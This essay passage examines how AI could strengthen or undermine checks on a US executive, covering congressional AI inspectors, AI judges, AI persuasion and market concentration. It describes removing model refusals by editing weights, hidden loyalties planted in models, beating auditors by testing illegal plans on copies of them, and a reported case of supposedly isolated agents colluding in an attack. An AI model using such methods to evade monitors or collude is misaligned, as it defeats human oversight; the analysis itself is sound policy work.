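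Changing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is an even more direct way to remove a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, found that in 13 openly available models, the tendency to refuse harmful requests depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. When the researchers edited the weights to suppress this pattern, the models largely stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. A government that holds a model's weights could do the same without asking the developer.

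The developer can also change its mind. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi notes that the United States Constitution gets some of its strength from being hard to amend, but thinks it is too early to make Anthropic's text equally rigid because the company still has a lot to learn. Anthropic tells Claude not to resist retraining, even when it disagrees. This is sensible, since an AI with mistaken values that fought correction would be dangerous, but it means Claude will refuse to help a tyrant only as long as the people who train it want it to.

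A government could make it harder to change a model secretly by dividing control over it. A law might require a court or a committee of Congress to approve each new version of a model that has power over citizens, and to keep a digital fingerprint of the approved weights. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, but a matching fingerprint wouldn't show whether the approved version would refuse the order to clear the square. The court or committee would need its own experts and computers to find that out.

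## Could AI working for Congress and the courts check an automated executive?

Congress and its support agencies employ tens of thousands of people, while the executive branch employs nearly three million. Jordan Fisher expects AI to widen this gap, because AI multiplies labour and the executive already has most of the workers. In *Rapid fire governance* he proposes giving Congress and the courts powerful AI, preferably before the executive gets it.

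### Fisher's design

Under the proposal, every member of Congress would have access to AI as strong as the executive's best, and the law would guarantee Congress as much computing power as the executive has. Congress would use some of that power to run automated inspectors, which both branches would vet for impartiality. The inspectors would have access to all inputs to and outputs from the executive's AI, including its written reasoning. If they found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing. Fisher thinks speed is essential because a fast AI might do years' worth of damage during a month's delay.

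Congress would also need to trust its inspectors. A developer can build a secret loyalty into a model, and access to the model's weights may not be enough to find it, so Fisher also wants audits of the training data and training process. AI would carry out these audits and, if it found nothing wrong, erase what it had learned to protect the developers' trade secrets.

Somebody would still have to vouch for the first auditing AI. Fisher wants people to audit it while humans still build these systems, because the builders can notice and report misconduct. Each trusted AI would then help audit the next, in what he calls a "trust relay". A single bad audit could corrupt everything after it. If each audit had a 95 percent chance of being sound, a chain of ten would have only about a 60 percent chance of being sound throughout. Fisher therefore wants AIs from several independent developers, each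 with its own chain of audits, to check one another.

Fisher tries out the design in a short story. A president asks the FBI's AI to investigate a political rival as a terrorist. A sealed AI working for Congress reads every such request and forwards only the suspicious ones to a small Senate subcommittee, so that secrets don't leak. The AI flags this request, and the senators approve 10 billion tokens (small pieces of text) of computing, which cost about $10,000.

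At that price, an inspector could read a trillion tokens a day for $365 million a year, less than half the budget of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. Reading everything may therefore be affordable, but the senators' time to review what the inspector flags is harder to expand. Suppose the executive's AI makes 10 million decisions a day, ten of them illegal. If the inspector catches nine of those but also flags one lawful decision in every 10,000, the senators will receive about 1,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than 1 percent of the flags will be real, and the senators would soon need another AI to choose which ones they read.

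The congressional check eventually fails in the story. During a foreign cyberattack, Congress lets the executive use more of the country's computing power, which leaves too little for a proper audit of a new AI that the president wants. Only a group of volunteers discovers that this AI is secretly willing to break the Constitution. The plot is a good argument against relying on a guarantee of equal computing power, since a frightened Congress can vote to suspend it.

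### Why one chamber can't pull the plug

Jagdish Chadha overstayed his American student visa, and the Justice Department decided to let him remain. The immigration statute allowed either house of Congress to overrule such a decision, and in 1975 the House of Representatives voted to have him deported. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that this "legislative veto" was unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that the House was lawmaking, because its vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Lawmaking requires both houses to pass a measure and present it to the president, who may veto it.

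A vote by one house to stop paying for the executive's AI would change the duties of Treasury officials and contractors in the same way. Congress couldn't avoid the problem by calling the vote a resolution, because Madison foresaw that trick at the Constitutional Convention and the delegates added a clause to prevent it.

The Court listed four main powers that one house may use alone: the House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, approve appointments and approve treaties. In Fisher's story, Congress approves each new government AI much as the Senate confirms cabinet members. But an AI is not an officer of the United States, so the power over appointments probably wouldn't cover it. A law that let a congressional committee approve new models would be unconstitutional for the same reason the vote against Chadha was. Congress could require a new statute for each model, but developers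 release models much faster than Congress passes statutes.

The Court voted 7–2. Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* summarises Justice Byron White's objection that modern government needs more flexibility to keep the branches in balance. His argument is stronger if the executive can do in an afternoon what used to take a year. But a veto by one house can itself be oppressive. Justice Lewis Powell thought the House had in effect judged one man's case. Jefferson had criticised Virginia's legislature for taking that power from the courts.

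The ruling weakened other checks as well. Congress had originally allowed itself to end a national emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. After *Chadha*, it changed the law to require a resolution that the president can veto, so a president with 34 loyal senators can now keep an emergency going. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

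Congress can avoid much of this difficulty by making its permission expire. The U.S. Supreme Court said that time limits and reporting duties are well within Congress's power. It also quoted Madison's prediction that Congress would give doubtful laws an end date so that they would need renewal instead of repeal. The Constitution already treats the army this way by barring Congress from funding it for more than two years at a time.

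Suppose Congress funded AI in policing and surveillance for only 60 days at a time. To end the funding early over the president's veto, it would need 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. When the 60 days ran out, 218 representatives could end the funding by refusing to renew it.

This would also let a bare majority in one house threaten to switch off useful systems to win an unrelated argument. Congress could reduce the harm by providing several years of funding for AI that pays pensions and keeping the short limits for AI that can spy on people or arrest them.

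A president can also sometimes fund work without Congress's approval. During a government shutdown, agencies may continue work that protects life or property, and a president would surely say that this includes policing. In 2019 Trump took $3.6 billion from military construction to build a border wall after Congress had refused to give him all the money he wanted for it. An expiry date would therefore work best when private companies run the computers, since they may stop serving a customer who can't lawfully pay. If the government owned its data centres, it could keep them running past that date as long as it had electricity and technicians who followed orders.

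### Inspectors who may only report

In 1985 Congress passed a law to reduce the federal deficit. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit agency, would calculate the spending cuts, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. Only Congress could remove the comptroller general from office. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that someone Congress can remove may not execute the law. The Court quoted a lower court's reasoning that an official must fear and obey whoever can remove him, and it reasoned that this was true even if Congress never used the power.

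The Court rejected the argument by the law's supporters that the comptroller general's job was mechanical. It said the job required judging facts and interpreting the statute, and that interpreting a law in order to carry it out means executing it.

This reasoning applies easily to software. Congress could retrain an AI inspector whenever it liked, so the inspector would be at least as dependent on Congress as the comptroller general was. Congress could not pass a law that stopped payments automatically whenever its inspector found a violation, because the inspector would then be interpreting the law and giving the president orders.

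An inspector that only read records and reported to Congress would be much easier to defend constitutionally. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court said that people appointed by Congress may investigate and inform but may not enforce the law. Together with the 2026 *Slaughter* decision on firing officials, that ruling leaves Congress to choose between an inspector that can give orders inside the executive but must generally answer to the president, and one that the president can't remove but that may do little more than report.

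Reports can still lead to impeachment, a refusal to renew funding or the rejection of a nominee, and one house can do any of these alone. Congress could also require agencies to notify people when an inspector thinks an agency has violated their rights, which would help them challenge secret surveillance in court.

The president would probably resist giving Congress all of his AI's records, since they would include confidential advice. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let government archivists screen Richard Nixon's papers and tapes, partly because the archivists worked for the executive branch. Like the archivists, Fisher's sealed AI would keep most of what it reads from everyone else, but it would work for Congress, so a court might treat its reading as Congress's own.

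Congress must also want to oversee the executive. Rozenshtein proposes creating an independent inspector general for AI with access to classified systems and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. He accepts that members who understand AI may still defer to the president. Fisher's inspectors would give Congress the means to resist, but most members have little motive to use them when the president's party controls both houses.

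Congress could partly solve this problem by giving the minority party its own access to the inspectors. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency, although courts have never settled whether they can sue if the agency refuses. A similar rule for AI records, with a clear right to sue, would give the inspectors' findings to members who wanted to use them.

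### Firing the inspectors

The United States already has inspectors inside the executive branch. The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed them in federal agencies to look for waste and lawbreaking and to report to both Congress and their agencies. The president can fire them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons.

On 24 January 2025 Trump fired 17 of them without that notice. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that the firings covered all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors, and that the eight who sued had each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". CBS News lists the Department of Veterans Affairs among the affected agencies, and a DOGE engineer later used AI there to choose which contracts to cancel.

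Judge Ana Reyes refused the fired inspectors general emergency relief in February. At a hearing the next month, she worried that reinstating them would achieve little, because the president could immediately put them on leave and then remove them again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. In September she ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law but that she could not reinstate them, because missing 30 days of work was not "irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, Government Executive reported.

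A judge agreed that the president had violated the statute protecting the inspectors, but they still lost their jobs. The law could only delay a dismissal, so a court could restore little once the president had skipped the delay. *Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to write a stronger law, though a rule that requires only notice and reasons may survive it.

An AI inspector that an agency controlled would be even easier to disable than a human inspector is to fire. The agency could cut off some of its data or retrain it to ignore a category of violations, without sending anyone a dismissal notice. The eight inspectors could go to court and talk to reporters, which software can't do on its own behalf. A law on automated inspectors would therefore have to name people who could sue when an agency tampered with one, and give control over changes to the inspector to someone outside the agency.

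Fisher's idea that both branches should vet the inspectors would help here if neither branch could change them alone. But either branch could then block an update, and an inspector a year behind the executive's AI might miss a great deal.

People would still have to maintain the inspectors, so legal protections for ordinary civil servants matter too. In October 2026, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the claim that the Constitution lets the president ignore those protections. He wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system, Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge*. Other cases on the question are still in progress. If the administration wins them, the president could fire engineers who report that somebody has altered an inspector.

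### Auditors with the same blind spots

Fisher argues that if several AIs audit one another, the whole system would fail only if every chain of trust broke at the same time. This is less reassuring if the AIs make the same mistakes.

Suppose two auditors each miss 10 percent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given violation 1 percent of the time. If their mistakes are correlated, the probability that both miss it is m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

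| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Missed out of 1,000 violations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

If the two auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second auditor catches only 36 percent of what the first missed, compared with 90 percent if their misses were independent.

Current models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with three wrong options, models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. This rate of agreement is a different measure from ρ, so it can't be used directly in the formula. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the mistakes of the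 larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher scores to models that resemble it. If Congress bought its AI inspectors from the executive's supplier, they might rate the executive's models too highly. Buying from a rival should help somewhat, but the rival may have trained its models on much of the same text.

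These studies used test questions and job applications, not attempts to hide a crime. An executive that wanted to break the law and had copies of both auditors could test 100 versions of an illegal plan on them. Even if the auditors were independent and together missed only 1 percent of such plans, the executive would have a 63 percent chance of finding a version that both approved, assuming each version had a separate chance of passing. If they together missed 6.4 percent, it would almost certainly find one. Congress would have to keep its auditors secret from the executive, which is hard to reconcile with Fisher's wish for both branches to vet them.

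AI systems might also work together on purpose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, investigated OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, in which agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The incident is strong evidence that auditors need better separation than OpenAI gave its agents. It doesn't show that a rival company's auditor would join the systems it was auditing, because all of these agents came from one company and were working on similar tasks.

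Fisher's inspectors would also depend on reading the executive AI's reasoning, and this may be getting less useful. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is harder to monitor. Even with access to all of that reasoning, an inspector might not learn why the system had acted.

Congress would therefore be unwise to rely only on AIs that read what other AIs have written. Simple programs could compare the executive's records with bank payments and court filings, and human investigators could interview the people affected. These methods would miss many violations too, but probably different ones. If the law allowed it, Congress could also plant fake violations in the records and count how many each auditor missed and how many they all missed. This would directly measure the correlation between the auditors' errors, at least for the kinds of violation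 that someone thought to plant.

### How AI decides cases

Fisher also wants an AI-powered judiciary, so that courts can keep up with a fast executive. In his story, the FBI's AI files its case against the president's rival, and an automated hearing begins five minutes later, where an AI defends her. A human judge then decides whether the case should go to a full trial.

The defender does well at the hearing, but the search before it is alarming. The government's AI gets the rival's email with very little argument, on the ground that a machine will read it and later forget it. The Fourth Amendment requires good reason for a search because the founders had seen British officers search homes and shops at will. If automated searches need less justification, a president could order thousands of them a day and wait for one to find something.

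AI can decide prepared cases quite well. Eric Posner, who had argued in *The Executive Unbound* that law does little to restrain presidents, and Shivam Saran tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave it an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the ruling under appeal agreed with precedent. The human judges were influenced by sympathy but not much by precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and instructions meant to make it behave more like the judges had little effect.

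In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a dispute over a car accident from an experiment that others had run with 61 federal judges. GPT-5 reached what the researchers considered the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

Some versions of the case used a flexible legal standard, and judges who departed from the expected answer in those versions may have been using the discretion the standard allows. Still, a court that follows precedent regardless of who the parties are would be useful against a president who expects favours. It would be less useful when the law is vague or unjust, and many disputes about presidential power reach the Supreme Court because the law is vague.

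The experiments also gave every judge an agreed set of facts. In a real case against the government, much of the work is finding out what officials did and whether they are lying. Two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, had to withdraw rulings in 2025 after staff used AI to help draft them and serious errors went unnoticed. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a judge who has stopped checking drafts will miss the ones that remain.

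AI could help courts most by finding patterns. Australia's tribunal kept rejecting Robodebt's averaging method one case at a time. An AI that read all of the tribunal's decisions could have shown that these cases involved the same mistake. But somebody would still have had to bring a case that could stop the scheme. In *Chadha*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that federal courts have no "roving mandate" to correct agencies and must wait for a real dispute, which would remain true even if judges worked faster.

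### A judge that someone can retrain

The Declaration of Independence accused the king of making judges depend on him for their jobs and salaries. To prevent this, the Constitution lets federal judges serve during "good Behaviour", which in practice means for life, and forbids Congress to cut their pay. A president who dislikes their rulings can appeal or wait for vacancies. Trump in his first term and Joe Biden in his only term each appointed about 235 judges, a little over a quarter of the roughly 870 with life tenure.

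These protections would not make an AI independent, because it has no salary or career to lose. Its independence would depend on who could change it. Anyone who retrained a model used by every court could change the outcomes of thousands of cases overnight, without waiting for judicial vacancies.

Immigration judges already face a milder version of this danger. They work for the Justice Department, which also argues for deportation in their courts. The administration has fired many of them, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that two of them, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, have a case that may reach the Supreme Court. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reports that in December 2026 a federal judge let another former immigration judge's challenge go forward. If the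 department replaced these judges with a model it had trained, it could get different decisions without firing anyone.

Congress could freeze a judicial model for a fixed term and let changes apply only to future cases. This would imitate life tenure and share its main drawback, since a frozen model would repeat any mistake in every similar case until the term ended. Human judges also make mistakes, but hundreds of them rarely make the same one, and appeals let some judges correct others. An appeal from one copy of a model to another would offer little protection, so a court would want a different model or a person to hear it.

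Freezing a model would create another problem if one side could get a copy. The government could test thousands of versions of its argument on the copy and file only one that won, which no lawyer can do with a human judge. Giving the other side a copy would help, but the government could usually afford to run more tests than a person fighting deportation.

The Constitution probably rules out most of this for federal courts, because it gives the judicial power to judges with life tenure. But in *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court let magistrate judges, who do not have life tenure, hear evidence and recommend a ruling, as long as a life-tenured judge made the final decision. An AI could recommend rulings under the same condition. The judge could ask for a second model's recommendation, or read the file before seeing either recommendation.

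## Can voters still judge their rulers when AI shapes what they know?

Madison had called the government's dependence on the people the primary control on it. In 1798 he had to defend that control after Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. The act protected President John Adams but not his rival, Vice President Thomas Jefferson, and prosecutors used it against editors who supported Jefferson.

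Madison drafted Virginia's protest, which called the right to examine public officials freely "the only effectual guardian of every other right" (reprinted by the National Constitution Center). He explained in the *Virginia Report of 1799* that the value of a vote depends on voters knowing the candidates' merits and being free to discuss them.

An election therefore restrains rulers only if voters know what the rulers did, can judge it for themselves, and can remove them. The Sedition Act left voting alone and attacked the knowledge and discussion that make it useful. It failed, since Adams lost in 1800. (The power to remove rulers can also fade by itself, if elections continue without deciding much.)

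### When the government does the talking

The First Amendment stops the government from silencing its critics, but it doesn't limit what the government says. Under this principle, called the government-speech doctrine, the Supreme Court has let a Utah city choose the monuments in its park and let Texas refuse a licence plate with a Confederate flag. The doctrine is sensible because without it, a health department that told people to stop smoking might also have to pay for the opposite message.

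Rozenshtein points out that the doctrine sets no limit on volume, which until now was limited by cost. Suppose a government wanted a 14-minute conversation with each of 170 million voters. Human callers paid $20 an hour would cost about $800 million. An AI might process 10,000 tokens per conversation. At a dollar per million tokens, the price in Fisher's story, the total would be $1.7 million.

Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which Congress investigates the president and an AI system responds by sending each citizen a different message. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads invented local crime statistics and a claim that the investigation threatens police funding. The law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. The system also persuades social media companies to rank news of the hearings lower.

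He concludes that the First Amendment does not constrain the government here. That seems right about the messages but too strong about the social media companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf, though officials may still try to persuade them.

Congress also regularly forbids agencies to spend money on "publicity or propaganda" it has not authorised. In 2005 its auditors found that the Education Department had broken this rule by secretly paying a commentator to promote its policies. The rule is weak because the auditors could only report the violation, but Congress could build on it. If agencies had to label their AI-written messages and publish every version, the parent and the student could compare what they had received.

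### Changing minds and changing votes

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people skilled at persuasion. (They first released the work in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.) Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

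| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

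The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. This is a problem for voters trying to judge for themselves, because a government could produce many claims without good evidence.

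In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. Among participants from the first three experiments who were contacted again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

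Political messages also have much smaller effects in real campaigns. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments on political advertisements and found that an advertisement changed vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in American general elections was zero.

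AI chatbots may persuade voters more effectively than advertisements do. In one experiment before the 2024 election, a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical advertisement, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). But these voters had agreed to take part in a study. Ethan Porter, who researches disinformation, told The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment.

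A 2026 judicial election in Wisconsin supports his view. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a group backing one candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters, and that just over 10,000 replied. If one in twenty of those who replied changed their vote, the campaign gained about 500 votes, far fewer than the 20,000-plus by which Joe Biden won the state in 2020.

A government that floods people with messages would face the same difficulty, since most people would ignore them. But an assistant that people choose to consult already has their attention. So far, few people use one for politics. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) puts the share at 8 percent of adults. Two-fifths of those, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. About half of adults already use chatbots for something,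 though, so the political share could grow quickly.

### A political assistant for everyone

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks such assistants could make rulers easier to control. Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) compares AI to the printing press. Printing made information easier to get, and AI also makes it easier to find what is relevant, analyse it and understand it. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and their representatives see what is happening, weigh trade-offs and contest power. He doesn't mean a machine that settles political questions, since many of those are conflicts of values.

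Hall's plan has three layers. In the first, AI would inform people. In the second, it would represent them. In the third, rules would stop the companies that own the AI from using it against its users. The second layer is the most novel. Few parents can attend every school board meeting, but an AI delegate could read the minutes, warn a mother that the board plans to close her son's school, and draft her objection. It could also record how each member voted, so she would know whom to blame at the next election.

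Officials might behave better just because they expected this. Hall cites James Snyder and David Strömberg's research on American newspapers, which found that legislators worked harder where the press covered them more. Local newspapers have been closing for years, so an assistant that monitors the school board could be valuable. It would still need records to read and reporters to find what the minutes omit.

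Early tests of the first layer are encouraging. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot built on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others the ordinary digital guide. The chatbot's users answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on how they voted. Macdonald (2026) reports that a Canadian chatbot that explained party positions also taught people something without much affecting their choice of party.

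These results suggest that a chatbot can inform voters without steering them. They don't yet show that it helps voters control politicians, who face little pressure from people who learn more but vote the same way they would have anyway.

General-purpose chatbots are less reliable. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an October 2026 test of seven chatbots. About 14 percent of answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 6 percent contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic replied that the way the researchers accessed the chatbot might have bypassed some safeguards, but the researchers said they got similar results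 in a separate comparison with the ordinary website.

### Letting AI speak for people

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of the "Habermas Machine", an AI named after a philosopher of public debate. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would accept, the members criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. They still had to write their own opinions on each question, which limits how many questions anyone can help decide.

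More recent systems let an AI agent take a person's place in the discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 Americans to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. On average, participants rated their satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They considered the agents about as fair as speaking for themselves, although one participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled".

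The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Elections give each citizen one vote, but in these discussions a citizen with a better or more stubborn agent would have more say. Limiting message length and randomizing the speaking order would help, but the differences between models would remain unless every citizen relied on the same company's model.

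An agent may also misrepresent the person it speaks for. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI agents with a real South Korean panel that met in 2017 to discuss whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents were built from participants' survey records, but they didn't match the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. An interview like the one Anthis and colleagues used might produce a better agent. But each discussion in their study included only one real person, so it can't show whether agents would reach the same decisions as a group of people.

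People may not notice a bad agent. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects chose between two agents that had learned their preferences in different ways. The subjects picked the more accurate agent 56 percent of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. The choices were not political, but political choices are hardly easier to check.

Hall reports similar problems in his own experiments. Small changes to the wording of a shareholder proposal reversed an AI's voting recommendation, and agents given repetitive work more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done. He wants to try delegates first where mistakes would do little harm.

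A good reason to let AI watch politicians long before letting it vote is that its mistakes would do less harm. A false alarm about the school board wastes a voter's evening, while an AI that votes for its owner and misunderstands what they want could help put the wrong person in office for years. It would also have to know how its owner votes, and the company running it might keep a record. American states adopted the secret ballot in the late nineteenth century partly because employers and party workers could see how people voted.

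### One question about an executive order

Suppose the president orders agencies to withhold highway money from states that won't hand over their voter lists. Twelve states sue, and a judge suspends the order for those twelve because Congress never attached this condition to the money. The government appeals. Maria, who lives in one of the twelve states, asks her AI assistant whether the order is legal. A good answer would tell her about the suspension, the judge's reason, the government's reply and the appeal.

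The company that provides the assistant may want the president's goodwill. It could instruct the model to rely on official sources when answering questions about executive orders. Maria would then read that the order protects elections and is in force in most of the country. Both statements are defensible, but she would not learn about the judge.

Companies can make such changes overnight. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. People noticed because the answers were absurd, but would be much less likely to notice one missing court ruling. Publishing instructions would expose the change in Maria's case, but not a bias that came from training. Outside testers could look for that bias by regularly asking every major assistant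 the same political questions. Hall also wants something like a fiduciary duty, which would require the assistant to put its user's interests before the company's.

Officials might instead phone the company and mention its federal contracts. *Vullo* forbids such threats, but Maria can't sue over a call she doesn't know about. Even if she found out, her suit might fail. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who said officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts couldn't sue, because they hadn't adequately connected the pressure to the harm. The company could sue but might prefer to keep its contracts. Congress could require officials to publish any request to change an assistant's answers, and could give affected users a right to sue.

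Perhaps nobody interfered, and Maria told the assistant last year that she admires the president and likes short answers. MIT researchers collected 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 election and found them "sensitive to steering" (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). David Rand, who studies persuasion at Cornell, keeps a standing instruction for his own chatbots to give him the truth and not what he wants to hear (Marketplace, 2026, *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI*). The law should let Maria use a partisan assistant, just as it should let her read a partisan newspaper. But the provider could show her which stored facts shaped the answer and offer the answer it would give someone it knows nothing about.

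Rand also recommends asking several models the same question. If a friend's account with the same company gives a different answer, Maria's settings are the likely cause. If another company's assistant mentions the judge, she should suspect her provider. But if officials have pressed every large company, the assistants may all give the same answer. Maria would then need the ruling itself, a reporter who has read it, or perhaps an open model on her own computer, which would be harder for officials to influence.

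## Does spreading AI among companies, states and citizens protect liberty?

Maria might turn to an open model because officials would find it hard to control every source of AI. Madison similarly counted on a variety of interests and religious sects to stop any one group from oppressing the rest. A country could apply his idea to AI by ensuring that many companies, states and citizens have capable systems.

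Madison's argument assumes that each rival can resist the others. It also assumes that no rival can do terrible harm alone, which may not be true of rivals with advanced AI.

### Nine changes of leader

Epoch AI, a research group, ranks AI models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for almost a year from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

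This looks like fierce competition, but almost half of those models overtook another from the same company. In a later list of record-setting models from Epoch AI, the lead passed between companies nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The days that each company spent in the lead, from the release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, are much less even:

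| Company | Days in the lead | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 5% |

The size of the lead matters more than who holds it. Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's best model by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 0.8 points is about three weeks of progress. At the end of July 2026, the best models from Google, Meta and xAI were about 8 points, or roughly seven months, behind Fable 5. A three-week lead is probably too short for one company to overpower another. A seven-month lead might be long enough if AI were doing most of the research by then. A company could also keep its best model out of the rankings by not releasing it.

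AI companies don't check one another as Madison's branches of government do, even when they are evenly matched. The Senate can reject a president's nominee, but OpenAI can't block a model that Anthropic wants to release, or inspect how Anthropic trained it. Companies mostly compete for customers, and the government is a very large one. Competition therefore protects citizens poorly when the government wants obedient suppliers, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

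The leading companies also answer to the same government. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. ProPakistani, a news site, reports that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch because of a US government directive. If that is right, the government could cut off access to the world's top-ranked model within weeks of its release.

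### Who checks the companies?

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring, and a committee of independent directors would receive all the reports.

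The accord "creates no new regulatory requirements", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. A company can therefore hire the auditor it prefers. The directors may not be very independent either. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholders' votes and can replace the directors.

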